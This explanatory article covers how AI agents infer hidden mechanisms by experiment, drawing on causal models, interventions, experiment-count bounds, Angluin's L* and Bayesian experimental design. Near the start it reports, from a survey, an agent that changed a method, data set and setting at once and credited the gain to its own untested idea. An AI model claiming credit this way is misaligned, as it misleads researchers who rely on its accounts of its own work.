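# How AI Agents Discover Hidden Mechanisms by Experiment

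## What does it mean to discover a hidden mechanism by experiment?

A mechanism is the parts inside a system and the way they act on each other to produce what the system does. Often nobody can look at the parts directly. A clinician infers damage in a patient's brain from the patient's speech, and an engineer infers a fault in a sealed instrument from its dials. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, called this the problem of the black box and traced it to electrical engineering. An engineer receives a sealed box, may apply any voltage to its input terminals, reads the output terminals, and has to work out what is inside. In one of Ashby's cases, a secret bomb-sight had gone wrong, and somebody had to decide whether it was worth repairing without opening it.

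Researchers have recently begun to give this work to AI agents. An agent here is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a passage), or a larger system around one, that takes actions such as running experiments and uses the results to decide what to do next. It may study a simulated world, a living cell or another neural network. Whether to rely on the mechanism it reports depends on the kind of evidence it gathered, and most of the distinctions needed to judge that evidence are older than AI.

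The investigation runs in a loop. The agent records what the system does (observation), proposes a mechanism that would explain it (hypothesis), and works out what that mechanism implies for an untried case (prediction). It then changes something in the system to see what happens (intervention), and keeps, alters or drops the hypothesis (revision). *Strong Inference* (Platt, 1964) urged scientists to follow a strict version of this loop, in which they write down several rival hypotheses, devise an experiment whose every possible outcome would exclude at least one of them, run it cleanly, and repeat the process with the hypotheses that survive.

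Discovering a mechanism by experiment differs from blind search in how the next experiment is chosen. Ashby pointed out that for someone who knows nothing about a box, throwing a die to set the switches is as defensible as any other method, because no fact yet favours one test over another. Two rival hypotheses give the experimenter a reason to choose, since only tests for which they predict different results can tell them apart. A search that tries many settings and keeps the best may find an excellent one without explaining why it works. The experiment must also be able to show that the hypothesis is wrong. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, describes an agent that changes a method, a data set and a numerical setting at once and credits the improvement to its own idea. The agent hasn't tested that idea, because any of the changes could have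 produced the improvement.

Agents can easily test hypotheses without revising them. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, compared two agents with the same language model and computing tools. Both were asked which crystal structure a simulation favours for each compound in a family, and why. One agent planned, executed and replanned. It spent 83 per cent of its steps on tests and none on updating a stated belief. The other had to register each hypothesis with a probability, could change that probability only by attaching evidence, and could declare a hypothesis supported only at 0.8 or above and refuted only at 0.2 or below. One of its hypotheses started at 0.35 and ended refuted at 0.16. The comparison used three runs per agent and counted only explicit updates, so the planning agent may have revised its view without recording it. Recording probabilities also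 does not guarantee severe tests. Across three such research questions, every hypothesis that started above 0.7 was eventually supported, and Takahara and Mizoguchi allow that the agent may not have tested these hypotheses hard enough.

### Two switches and a lamp

A box has two switches on the outside, A and B, and a lamp. Someone has found that the lamp is lit with both switches on, but dark with only A on or only B on. The rule "the lamp is on if both switches are on" fits these results, and so does "the lamp is on if the switches are in the same position". If the lamp depends only on the current positions of the switches, no other rule fits, because a rule specifies whether the lamp is on for each of four settings, and the results already fix three of them.

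| Switch A | Switch B | Lamp, as seen | "On if both are on" | "On if they agree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | light | light | light |
| on | off | dark | dark | dark |
| off | on | dark | dark | dark |
| off | off | not yet tried | dark | light |

Turning both switches off once is enough to tell the two rules apart, whereas repeating the settings already seen would not help, even a thousand times. A blind search would do almost as well on a box this small. But twenty switches have more than a million settings, so an investigator who can identify a setting where two rules predict different results has a very large advantage.

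Agents follow the same pattern when they study neural networks. *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024) describes a test from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which agents probe artificial "neurons" with a planted mechanism, one that the researchers built in so they would know the right answer. In Gordon's example, an agent feeds in words, notices that the neuron responds strongly to "car", and tries planes and boats to see what else it responds to. The agent might then report that the neuron is selective for road transportation and not for air or sea travel. The planted answer is "ground transportation". The two descriptions agree on cars, planes and boats but disagree on trains, so trying "train" next would distinguish between them.

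The assumption that the lamp depends only on the present switch positions may be wrong. Ashby imagined recording a pendulum every quarter of a second and finding it at 30 degrees, then 10, then 24 on the far side. When the experimenter held it at 10 degrees and let go, it stood at 3 a quarter of a second later. The same angle had led to two different results because the list of variables left out the pendulum's angular velocity. Adding it made the behaviour regular again. An experimenter who gets both light and darkness from the same switch setting should suspect a missing variable too, perhaps which switch moved last.

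Suppose now that the lamp stays dark with both switches off. The table is complete and the rule is "on if both are on", but the table doesn't determine how the box is wired. Ashby used nearly the same example, a network that conducts only when two relays are both energised. Drawing on a result of the mathematician Claude Shannon, he noted that such a network can take indefinitely many forms.

So the investigator lifts the lid and finds a wire, W, somewhere between the switches and the lamp. A meter shows that W is live exactly when both switches are on. This doesn't prove that W lights the lamp, because W might be a side branch that leads nowhere while the lamp gets its signal by another route. Or the lamp might need both W and a separate live connection from switch A.

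| Test | Lamp follows W | W is a side branch | Lamp needs W and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any switch setting, W left alone | light only if both on | light only if both on | light only if both on |
| Both switches on, W cut | dark | light | dark |
| Both switches off, W forced live | light | dark | dark |

Watching the box produces the same record under all three wirings, even with the lid off and a meter on the wire. Cutting W shows whether the lamp can light without it, and forcing W live shows whether W alone is enough to light the lamp. Telling the three wirings apart requires both tests.

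People use the word "understanding" for at least three different achievements here. The four-row table is enough to predict the box's behaviour, which is all one wants for many purposes, but it doesn't show what happens when somebody cuts a wire. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) deals with models that fit the same past observations but predict different results under intervention.

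Predicting the effects of new interventions is a second and harder achievement. In *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, Pearl (2009) gives the example of an engineer's diagram of logic gates. A reader of the diagram can work out what the output will be if someone sets an inner wire to 0, ties it to another wire or swaps one gate for another, even though the designer never considered these changes. Pearl saw this ability as the essence of causation, and he said that deep understanding includes knowing how a thing would behave in circumstances that have not arisen.

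Knowing the internal mechanism can require still more. Even if we know that the lamp follows W, we may not know how the two switches combine to make W live. The connection could be a pair of contacts in series, or a chain of gates that inverts both signals, detects whether either switch is off, and inverts the answer. Every test on A, B and W gives the same result for both designs, so an investigator could predict the result of every available intervention without knowing how that part works. How much detail we need depends on the question. Ashby remarked that a radio set has one diagram of connections if one considers it electrically and another if one considers it mechanically.

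### Causal models, interventions and access

Researchers write down a box like this as a structural causal model: a diagram of which variables affect which, with an equation for each variable. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) gives the standard form,

X := f(parents of X, U)

where the parents are the variables with arrows leading into X, and U stands for background influences that the model leaves unexplained. The sign ":=" means that the right-hand side determines the left, which is a stronger statement than that the two are equal. If the lamp follows W, the model is W := (A and B), Lamp := W.

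Observing a system means recording what it does without changing it. An intervention sets or alters some part or input, and in the model it replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. For example, cutting W, usually written do(W = off), replaces the equation for W with "W := off". In the diagram, this removes the arrows into W but keeps the arrow from W to the lamp. Observing a value gives different information from setting it. If we see that W is off, we learn that at least one switch is off, but we learn nothing about the switches by cutting W ourselves. Similarly, in Pearl's example, seeing wet grass makes it more likely that it rained, but wetting the grass ourselves does not change the chance that it rained.

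Ordinary equations don't preserve this distinction, as Pearl showed with a machine that doubles a number and then adds one, described by Y = 2X and Z = Y + 1. These equations can be rewritten as X = Y/2 and Y = Z − 1, which have the same solutions. To model forcing Y to be 0, we delete the equation for Y and set Y = 0. In the original version, the deleted equation is Y = 2X, so Z becomes 1 and X can be anything. In the rewritten version, it is Y = Z − 1, so X becomes 0 and Z can be anything. Both versions fit every observation of the undisturbed machine, but they disagree about whether X or Z responds to a change in Y. A mechanism is identifiable if some body of evidence could in principle single out one model from all its rivals, and whether such evidence exists is a separate question with its own theory.

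An agent's access determines what it can intervene on. With black-box access it sees only inputs and outputs, while with white-box access it can also read and change the internals. Flipping a switch is an intervention that needs only black-box access, but cutting W requires white-box access. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) formalize the black-box problem in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* An unknown function turns each query into a response. In one condition, the language model receives only randomly chosen query-response pairs. In the other, it can also choose each round to send a query, check whether a pair it proposes is valid, or stop and state a hypothesis.

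The wiring problem also arises in neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models with identical inputs and outputs can run radically different computations, and that one of them may rest on a brittle shortcut. It also warns that claiming an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than claiming to have identified the mechanism. In the lamp box, for example, cutting W darkens the lamp under two different wirings, so that result alone doesn't show which wiring is present.

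### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and puts out a probability for each token that might come next. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer. In a transformer each token position carries a long list of numbers, and the list passes through a stack of layers. Every layer contains components of two sorts, and each component computes something from the list and adds its result back in:

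list after the layer = list before the layer + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes how much weight to give the others (only earlier ones, in a model that writes text) and adds in a weighted mixture of what they hold. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the numbers there by learned values, passes them through a non-linear function and multiplies the result by more learned values. According to Barez and colleagues, MLPs often transform information and retrieve stored facts, whereas attention mainly routes information. The numbers computed for a particular input are called activations, while the learned values, called weights, stay the same across inputs.

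The components add their outputs together, so a researcher can remove or replace one contribution without changing the rest of that sum. This corresponds to cutting W in the lamp box. Several techniques do this, and with all of them later layers will react to the change. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one task, such as comparing two numbers. In the lamp box, the circuit for "both on" would include W if the lamp follows W, but not if W is a side branch.

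### Cells and networks

Agents use the loop mainly in automated science, where they study the natural world or a simulation of it, and in interpretability, where they study a neural network (the target model). The logic is the same in both, but the experiments differ greatly in cost and in which parts of the system they can observe or change.

*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) notes that agents can already run computational experiments in machine learning with no human involved. Most other sciences require a laboratory. The paper's test case was cognitive psychology, partly for convenience, since psychologists typically run their experiments online and write their theories as programs. Experiments in a wet laboratory are harder to automate. *Embodied Science* (2026) lists instrument drift, chance outcomes and accumulating uncertainty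 among the problems an autonomous laboratory must withstand over many cycles. Platt recalled a cell biologist who objected at a 1958 meeting that no two cells give the same properties. Some systems also cannot return to an earlier state. Ashby's examples were an enemy mine that explodes under investigation and an animal that learns during the experiment. A psychologist can start again with a fresh animal if the question is about the species rather than the individual.

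An artificial neural network has almost none of these drawbacks. Olah (2021), who studies such networks, compared this work with neuroscience in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*. A researcher can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as desired, without noise or fatigue, and return later to exactly the same neurons. The researcher can also read every connection and its strength, whereas a complete map of a brain's connections would still leave their strengths unknown. Switching off a neuron is trivial, and two laboratories can study the same network.

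The network remains hard to explain because interpretability researchers, who can take every measurement that biologists lack, must still find out which ones matter. Olah observed that nobody knows the range of functions a neuron might perform, so a researcher cannot simply write down a couple of hypotheses and design a test to separate them, as one can with the lamp. A neuron that responds to pictures of dogs' heads may detect the whole head, an ear, the way the fur parts, or something unrelated that tends to appear in the same pictures. Barez and colleagues add that the relevant computation may spread over many components, and that an explanation that passes a causal test may cover only one of several pathways.

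The settings overlap. Companies often offer a model only through a black-box interface, so outside researchers cannot inspect its internals. An agent that does science on a simulation can run fast, repeatable experiments, but its findings describe the simulation. Whether real crystals follow the rules that Takahara and Mizoguchi's agent found in its simulation is still an open question.

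## What can interventions reveal that observation cannot?

Two binary variables are enough to show the difference between intervention and observation. Suppose X and Y each take the values 0 and 1 equally often, and a long record of observations shows them agreeing 80 per cent of the time. At least three structural causal models produce this record. In one, X is a fair coin toss and Y matches it with probability 0.8. In another, Y is the coin toss and X matches it with probability 0.8. In a third, neither affects the other, but a hidden coin toss, U, influences both. If X and Y each match U about 89 per cent of the time, independently, they agree when both match it (0.79) or both miss it (0.01), about 0.8 in total.

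All three models give the same four frequencies: 0.4 for two 1s, 0.4 for two 0s, and 0.1 for each kind of mismatch. A longer record would only make estimates of these frequencies more precise, whereas forcing a variable to take a value can help distinguish the models.

| | X causes Y | Y causes X | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| See X = 1: chance that Y = 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Force X = 1: chance that Y = 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
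| Force Y = 1: chance that X = 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If Y causes X, or if U causes both, Y still comes up 1 half the time when an investigator forces X. An investigator who can force only X therefore cannot tell these two models apart, but forcing Y separates them.

Causes can also combine. If forcing X to 1 made Y equal 1 with probability 0.7, X would have to affect Y, since otherwise the probability would be 0.5. But X's influence could not explain all of the correlation in the passive record, because then the probability would be 0.8, as it is in that record.

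### Graphs that fit the same observations

With more variables, passive data can sometimes show the direction of an arrow through which variables are independent. Two variables are independent if learning the value of one does not change the probabilities for the other. They are independent given a third if this holds among cases where the third has the same value.

Three variables in a line, with Z in the middle, can be connected in four ways. The graphs X → Z → Y, X ← Z ← Y and X ← Z → Y all imply that X and Y are associated, and that the association disappears among cases with the same Z. The graph X → Z ← Y, which has a "collider" at Z, implies the reverse: X and Y are independent, but become associated among cases with the same Z. The lamp box has a collider at the wire W. If somebody sets each switch by a coin toss, the position of A carries no information about B. But when W is off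 and A is on, B must be off.

Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply exactly the same independences. The 25 graphs on three variables without loops fall into eleven equivalence classes. Only four graphs, the three colliders and the one with no arrows, are alone in their class. The six graphs that connect every pair of variables share one class because they imply no independences. Independences in passive data can narrow the choice to one class at best. An investigator who knows something about the form of the equations can sometimes narrow it further, but that knowledge has to come from another source.

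### How many experiments are enough?

Interventions break these ties. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) calculates how many are needed for N variables, a result first presented in 2005. In each experiment, the investigator randomises one or more variables, setting their values by something like a coin toss that is unrelated to the rest of the system. This removes the arrows into those variables, so the remaining associations show what they influence but not what influences them.

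If an experiment randomises a variable P but not another variable Q, an association between them that persists whichever other variables are conditioned on shows an arrow from P to Q. Without such an association, there may be an arrow from Q to P or no arrow at all. An experiment that randomises neither variable shows whether an arrow joins them, though perhaps not its direction. Randomising both gives no information about the link between them. In the worst case, every pair therefore needs two experiments, one that randomises only one of the variables and another that randomises either neither or only the other.

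If the investigator can randomise only one variable at a time, N − 1 experiments are enough for any graph with N variables, where N is greater than two. Suppose the investigator randomises every variable except the last, one per experiment. For any two of the randomised variables, each is randomised in an experiment where the other is not. For a pair that includes the last variable, one experiment randomises its partner and at least one other randomises neither. Eberhardt and colleagues report that choosing each experiment based on earlier results does not reduce the number of experiments needed in the worst case.

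Randomising many variables at once reduces the number to

⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. Eight variables need four experiments instead of seven, and a thousand need ten instead of 999. The proof works by repeated halving. One way to picture it is to label eight variables with the binary numbers 000 to 111. In the first experiment the investigator randomises the variables whose first digit is 1, in the second those whose second digit is 1, and in the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two labels differ somewhere, so at least one experiment randomises exactly one of the pair. But all three experiments randomise the variable labelled 111, which leaves no chance to see its incoming arrows. A fourth, passive experiment makes up for this. With only seven variables one can leave out that label, and three experiments are enough.

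Many real systems fall between these cases. Eberhardt and colleagues mention gene regulation, where a biologist can suppress several genes at the same time, although suppressing a gene is not the same as randomising its activity. If the investigator can randomise at most k variables at once, with k less than half of N, the number becomes

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) log₂ k

which for sixteen variables and a limit of four is seven experiments, as against fifteen with one variable at a time and five with no limit.

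These figures assume the worst case, in which an arrow connects every pair of variables and the investigator happens to randomise each variable before any of its causes. Prior knowledge can reduce the number of experiments needed, and so can missing arrows, which show up early. An agent that picks experiments by expected information gain tries to exploit this.

The bounds also depend on strong assumptions. One is that the system has no feedback loops. Another is that whether a case enters the sample does not depend on the variables under study, as it would if the records covered only people ill enough to be in hospital. A third is that the data show exactly the independences that the graph implies. This rules out accidental cancellation, where X raises Y directly but lowers it by the same amount through Z, so that X and Y look unrelated. The last is that the investigator identifies these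 independences without error, as if from unlimited data. Eberhardt and colleagues state that their bounds are combinatorial rather than statistical, and that statistical issues are critical in practice.

### When a common cause may be hidden

The X and Y example depends most on the assumption that no unmeasured variable influences two of the measured ones. Without that assumption, passive data may not show which variables an arrow joins, let alone its direction.

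Suppose V1 affects V2, V2 affects V3, and a hidden variable U affects both V2 and V3. Randomising V1 shows that it influences V2 and V3, but not whether it influences V3 directly or only through V2. The usual remedy of comparing cases with the same value of V2 fails here, because V1 and V3 are still associated in those cases even though V1 has no direct effect on V3. V2 is a collider between V1 and U, so among cases with the same V2, V1 carries information about U and hence about V3.

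Randomising V2 solves the problem by breaking the influence of V1 and U on it. V1 and V3 are then independent, which rules out a direct arrow between them. Eberhardt and colleagues point out that an investigator who randomised V3 second would learn only the direction of the arrow between V2 and V3, and would still have to randomise V2 in a third experiment. They conjectured, but did not prove, that N experiments on single variables always suffice when common causes may be hidden, or 2 log₂ N if the investigator can randomise many variables at once. The X and Y example took one experiment on each variable, which fits the first number.

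### Hard interventions and shift interventions

All the interventions so far have been hard ones, which fix a variable's value and cut it off from its causes. Laboratory controls often make a weaker change, called a shift intervention, which changes a variable's baseline but leaves its incoming arrows in place. For example, turning up a heater raises a room's temperature, but the weather outside still affects it.

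Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausaLab*, use shift interventions in a simulated laboratory where language-model agents study crystals. Each property of a crystal has a base value plus contributions from the properties that affect it. In the linear version, when an agent requests the value v for a property X, the simulator computes

X := v + (weight × value, summed over the parents of X)

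so that v replaces only the base value. Imagine a crystal whose temperature is 10 plus twice its radiation, with radiation at 5. The temperature starts at 20. A hard intervention that set it to 30 would give 30. The same request in this laboratory gives 40, because radiation still contributes 10. An agent that mistook one kind of intervention for the other would misread every such measurement, whereas an agent that knows the rule can use the extra 10 as evidence that something upstream affects temperature.

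A shift can still reveal the direction of an arrow, but the investigator has to compare Y's average before and after it. In the earlier example of X and Y, suppose the investigator can only nudge X, turning half of its 0s into 1s at random, so that X is now 1 in 75 per cent of cases. If X causes Y, the share of cases with Y = 1 rises from 50 to 65 per cent. If Y causes X, or a hidden cause drives both, the share stays at 50 per cent. X and Y remain associated under all three models, so a surviving association does not show that X affects Y, as it would after a hard intervention.

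### Machines with memory

Many systems also depend on their history, as the lamp box would if it mattered which switch moved last. Computer scientists describe such a box as a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states. Each input moves it from one state to another, and the output depends on the current state.

Edward Moore's *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) proves a limit on what experiments on the outside of such a machine can establish. For any machine and any finite experiment, other machines would have given exactly the same results, even though some further experiment would tell them apart. This is because a machine with enough states can count. Suppose a lamp changes between dark and lit at every press of a button, and an investigator stops after a thousand presses. A larger machine could behave identically for those thousand presses and then keep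 the lamp dark forever. Doubling the number of presses would rule out this machine, but not one that changes its behavior only after two thousand.

An investigator who knows the maximum number of states a machine can have, and can return it to its starting state, can determine its behaviour conclusively by experiment. If two machines with at most n states each ever behave differently, they do so on some sequence of at most 2n − 2 inputs, so it is enough to try every sequence of 2n − 2 inputs. A machine with at most ten states and two buttons would require 2¹⁸ sequences, or about 262,000, of eighteen presses each. The method is impractical for larger machines.

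### Angluin's algorithm

Dana Angluin found a much faster method that uses a second source of information. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) summarises the algorithm, L*, which she had published the year before. The learner can make two kinds of query. In a membership query, it chooses a sequence of inputs and gets the result. With a box of buttons, for example, it resets the box, presses the sequence and looks at the lamp. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete machine and asks whether that machine is correct. If not, the reply includes a counterexample, a sequence on which the proposed machine and the real one differ.

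The learner keeps its results in a table. *A Categorical Framework for Learning Generalised Tree Automata* (2020) gives the rules for this table. If two sequences have matching rows, the learner assumes for now that they lead to the same state. For example, a box might have two states and two buttons. Button *a* toggles a lamp, and button *b* does nothing. The learner knows only which buttons exist.

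The learner first looks at the lamp without pressing anything, then tries each button once from the start. The lamp is dark after no presses, lit after *a* and dark after *b*. So *b* seems to lead back to the starting state, but the result for *a* matches no state found so far. This means the table is not "closed", so the learner adds a second state and tries both buttons from there.

| Presses from the start | Lamp | State |
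|---|---|---|
| none | dark | 1 |
| *a* | lit | 2 |
| *b* | dark | 1 |
| *a*, *a* | dark | 1 |
| *a*, *b* | lit | 2 |

Every press from a known state now leads to a known state, so the learner can propose a complete machine. The proposal is correct, and the learner has used five membership queries and one equivalence query in total.

This run needed no counterexample because the lamp looks different in the two states. When several states look alike, the learner needs more help. For example, a box might have one button, three states and a lamp that is lit after two presses, five, eight and so on. The lamp is dark at the start and after one press, so the learner proposes a machine with one state that is always dark. The learner is told that this is wrong and given two presses as a counterexample. It adds this sequence to the table and finds a contradiction. No presses and one press appear to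 lead to the same state, yet one further press leaves the lamp dark in the first case and lights it in the second. The learner adds a column to record this difference.

| Presses from the start | Lamp now | Lamp after one more press |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | dark | dark |
| 1 | dark | lit |
| 2 | lit | dark |
| 3 | dark | dark |

The row for three presses is the same as the row for none, so the machine has three states and returns to the first after three presses. The hidden state plays the same role here as velocity does in Ashby's pendulum.

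If the smallest machine with the right behaviour has n states, and the longest counterexample has m inputs, L* runs in time polynomial in n and m. The number of states can be larger than a description of the behaviour would suggest. In an example from *Learning Nominal Automata* (2016), a machine that accepts only the sequences *aa* and *bb* needs five states. *Active Learning of Upward-Closed Sets of Words* (2025) states the theorem that L* finds the smallest machine. The real box may have redundant states, which neither kind of query would show.

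Neither membership queries nor equivalence queries alone are enough to learn finite-state machines efficiently. Suppose a lock opens for only one sequence of n binary digits. A machine with n + 2 states can implement it, but each failed attempt rules out only one sequence. Angluin shows that a learner who gets no counterexamples may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries, which is over a million for twenty digits. *Query learning of derived ω-tree languages in polynomial time* (2018) recounts Angluin's later result that equivalence queries alone do not give a polynomial-time method either.

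No one can answer an equivalence query about a cell or a crystal. A positive answer would guarantee that the real machine never behaves differently from the proposed one, and Moore proved that no finite experiment can guarantee this. Angluin replaces the query with random tests. The learner draws inputs at random, compares the proposed machine with the real one, and accepts the proposal if they agree every time. To be 95 per cent confident that the final machine errs on at most 1 per cent of inputs, it is enough to run 369 tests on the first proposal and about 70 more on each later proposal than on the one before. The guarantee covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. For example, a proposed machine that never opens would almost certainly pass 369 random tests against the twenty-digit lock, because it is right about nearly every sequence.

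### What the theorems take for granted

These results apply only after an investigator has chosen the variables. If somebody studying the lamp box treats two wires as a single variable, "activity inside the box", then forcing activity to be high could mean making either wire live, and the lamp might respond to only one of them. A mixture of systems causes similar trouble, which Eberhardt and colleagues treat as a form of the hidden-variable problem. If X causes Y in half of a set of boxes and Y causes X in the other half, forcing either variable to 1 gives the other a 65 per cent chance of being 1. This looks like feedback, although no box contains a loop.

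The experiments must also be possible. L* needs to reset the system to its starting state before every membership query, which cannot be done with an animal that learns. In CausaLab, agents can set only some of the properties. In some versions, a hidden disturbance also takes a new value after each intervention and shifts several properties at once. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) notes that causal identification requires adequate coverage of the possible actions. Without that coverage, a model may predict well under the actions that produced the data and fail under new ones.

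An investigator also needs enough data, because experiments produce individual outcomes, not the exact probabilities listed in the table for X and Y. Suppose an investigator forces X to 1 twenty times and decides that X affects Y if Y equals 1 at least fourteen times. This rule gives the wrong answer about 6 per cent of the time if X has no effect, and about 9 per cent of the time if X causes Y with probability 0.8. A weaker effect would take many more trials to detect, and an agent that tests hundreds of pairs will make some mistakes even with a much stricter rule.

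Finally, the true mechanism must be among the hypotheses. Angluin assumes that the learner's language contains at least one correct description of the target, and notes that the choice of language is crucial to success. Scientists rarely have this assurance, and Murphy built an agent for cases where they lack it. The agent keeps a pool of candidate models and prompts a language model to propose others when the best of them fits the data badly or fails to predict a new result. This check cannot detect a wrong model that predicts well. Because different hidden mechanisms can produce similar results under intervention, Murphy scores the agent on its predictions for new experiments rather than on whether it found the true mechanism.

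## How does an agent choose the next experiment?

An investigator who has several plausible hypotheses but can run only a few experiments wants the ones that best distinguish between the hypotheses. In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a way to calculate which experiments do this. According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, he used information theory to compare experiments whose purpose is simply to gain knowledge. His work led to the field that statisticians call Bayesian experimental design.

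The investigator gives every hypothesis a probability, and every hypothesis implies a probability for each possible outcome of an experiment. When an outcome arrives, the investigator applies Bayes' rule: multiply each hypothesis's probability by the probability it implied for that outcome, then rescale so that the results sum to one. Entropy measures the uncertainty that remains:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

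It is zero bits if one hypothesis is certain, one bit if two are equally likely, and 1.58 bits if three are. The expected information gain of an experiment x is the average drop in entropy over the outcomes y that it might produce:

EIG(x) = H(M) − Σ p(y | x) H(M | y, x)

where M is the unknown true hypothesis. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) notes that the roles of hypothesis and outcome can be exchanged without changing the result:

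EIG(x) = H(Y | x) − Σ p(m) H(Y | m, x)

Both expressions equal the mutual information between hypothesis and outcome, but the second is often easier to use. Its first term is the agent's current uncertainty about the outcome, and its second term is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. If the outcome is a fair coin toss under every hypothesis, the two terms cancel and the agent learns nothing from the experiment.

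Lindley proposed his criterion, expected information gain, without a decision-theoretic justification, which *Optimal experimental design* (2024) credits José Bernardo with supplying in 1979. Suppose a forecaster must state a probability for each hypothesis, and their score is the logarithm of the probability they gave the true one. As *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) explains, the expected information gain is how much the experiment is expected to raise that score.

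### The X and Y example in bits

In the earlier example of two correlated variables, either X causes Y, Y causes X, or a hidden cause drives both. Suppose the three hypotheses are equally likely. If an investigator forces X to 1, the chance that Y = 1 is 0.8 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the other two, which averages 0.6. The entropy of Y is therefore 0.971 bits. If the investigator knew which hypothesis was true, the entropy would be 0.722 bits under the first and 1 bit under each of the others, or 0.907 on average. The difference, about 0.064 bits, is the expected information gain from the experiment. Observing X and Y without intervening would provide no information about which hypothesis is true, because all three predict the same frequencies.

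| What the investigator believes | Watch | Force X | Force Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally likely | 0 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| After forcing X once and seeing Y = 1 | 0 | 0.072 | 0.057 |
| After forcing X once and seeing Y = 0 | 0 | 0.039 | 0.070 |
| "X causes Y" ruled out, the others equally likely | 0 | 0 | 0.073 |

The best second trial depends on the result of the first. If Y came up 1, "X causes Y" is now more likely, and the agent should force X again. If Y came up 0, the agent should force Y instead. Once "X causes Y" has been ruled out, only forcing Y gives any new information.

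"Ruled out" here means very unlikely, because no finite number of trials brings the probability to zero. If Y came up 1 in half of twenty trials, the probability would fall from a third to about 0.6 per cent.

### When the true hypothesis is not on the list

The calculation needs a list of hypotheses, which the experimenter can sometimes supply. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of how agents plan experiments, gives agents a list of candidate mechanisms for a catalyst, written as reactions. In the simplest, the catalyst binds the starting material and releases the product. In others, two catalyst molecules pair up, or an inhibitor deactivates the catalyst.

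Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the listed hypotheses. If all of them are false, the least bad one can still end up with nearly all the probability. The investigator can also choose the wrong experiment. Suppose X causes Y, but the investigator has listed only "Y causes X" and "hidden common cause". Forcing Y then seems to be the most informative experiment. When Y is forced, X comes up 1 about half the time, and after twenty trials with ten 1s the investigator is 99 per cent sure of a hidden common cause. Forcing X would expose the mistake, but its expected information gain is zero because both listed hypotheses predict the same result. More trials of forcing Y will only make the investigator more confident in a hidden common cause.

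Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, measured this problem with a benchmark on enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living things. Each of its 57 tasks simulates a reaction with a hidden rate law. The agent sets seven inputs (the concentrations of the substrate that the enzyme acts on, an inhibitor, a second substrate and the product, plus the amount of enzyme, the temperature and the acidity) and the simulator returns the initial rate. Only some of the inputs matter in any one task, and the agent isn't told which. The easy tasks use textbook laws such as Michaelis–Menten,

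rate = kEC / (K + C)

in which the rate rises with the substrate concentration C and levels off, E is the amount of enzyme, and k and K are constants. The medium tasks combine such laws, and the hard ones include mechanisms outside the standard library. The table gives the percentage of laws that each method recovered in the right algebraic form.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
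| Bayesian experimental design | 77.8 | 19.2 | 0 |
| Language model alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLM-AutoSciLab | 55.6 | 22.2 | 42.9 |

Bayesian design did best where the right law was likely to be in its library and failed completely on the hard tasks. Kabra and colleagues attribute this failure to the limited class of candidate laws. Its numerical error on those tasks was not much worse than LLM-AutoSciLab's (0.187 against 0.154), so it had found wrong laws that fitted the data fairly well. The language model alone tended to fall back on textbook formulas. That model was GPT-4o-mini, which is small and old, so its scores of zero are weak evidence about current models.

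In LLM-AutoSciLab, a small language model generates many candidate laws, and a larger one turns them into a main hypothesis, several alternatives and regions of the input space worth exploring. While confidence is low, the system runs experiments where the candidates' predictions differ most. Once a candidate looks stable, it switches to experiments that determine its details. It judges stability by refitting the law to random resamples of the data and checking whether the result changes.

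### The Model Discovery Agent

Murphy's Model Discovery Agent combines proposals of this kind with explicit Bayesian calculation. On the enzyme benchmark, it starts with measurements at three different substrate concentrations. Its initial pool contains nine textbook laws and up to twelve suggestions from a language model. It then repeats four steps.

In the first step, the agent fits the constants in each law to the data and gives the law a weight. In principle the weight is the law's prior probability times its marginal likelihood,

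p(data | m) = ∫ p(data | m, θ) p(θ | m) dθ

which averages the probability of the data over all the values that the constants θ might take. This penalises complexity without any extra rule. A law with many adjustable constants may fit very well at a few settings, but it fits badly at most others, and these bring down the average. For the enzymes, Murphy uses a standard approximation called BIC:

BIC = N ln(squared error / N) + C ln N

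where N is the number of measurements and C the number of fitted constants. Each law's weight is proportional to e^(−BIC/2). With 25 measurements, an extra constant that does nothing for the fit divides a law's weight by five. To pay for itself, it has to reduce the squared error by about 12 per cent.

The agent then checks the best law's predictions and, if their typical error is too large, asks the language model for six new laws. The prompt contains the data, the laws already tried, their errors, and the inputs that correlate most with the best law's errors. The language model only proposes laws, while numerical routines compute every weight, design and forecast. New laws are evaluated in the same way as old ones.

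The agent then prunes the pool, normally to no more than 24 laws, but to six when one law has more than 90 per cent of the weight and fits well. Murphy acknowledges that pruning can throw out a law that would have become useful later.

Finally, the agent chooses the next experiment. Exact expected information gain is slow to compute for such models, so the agent looks for the settings where the laws in the pool disagree most:

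V(x) = Σ p(m) (μₘ(x) − μ̄(x))²

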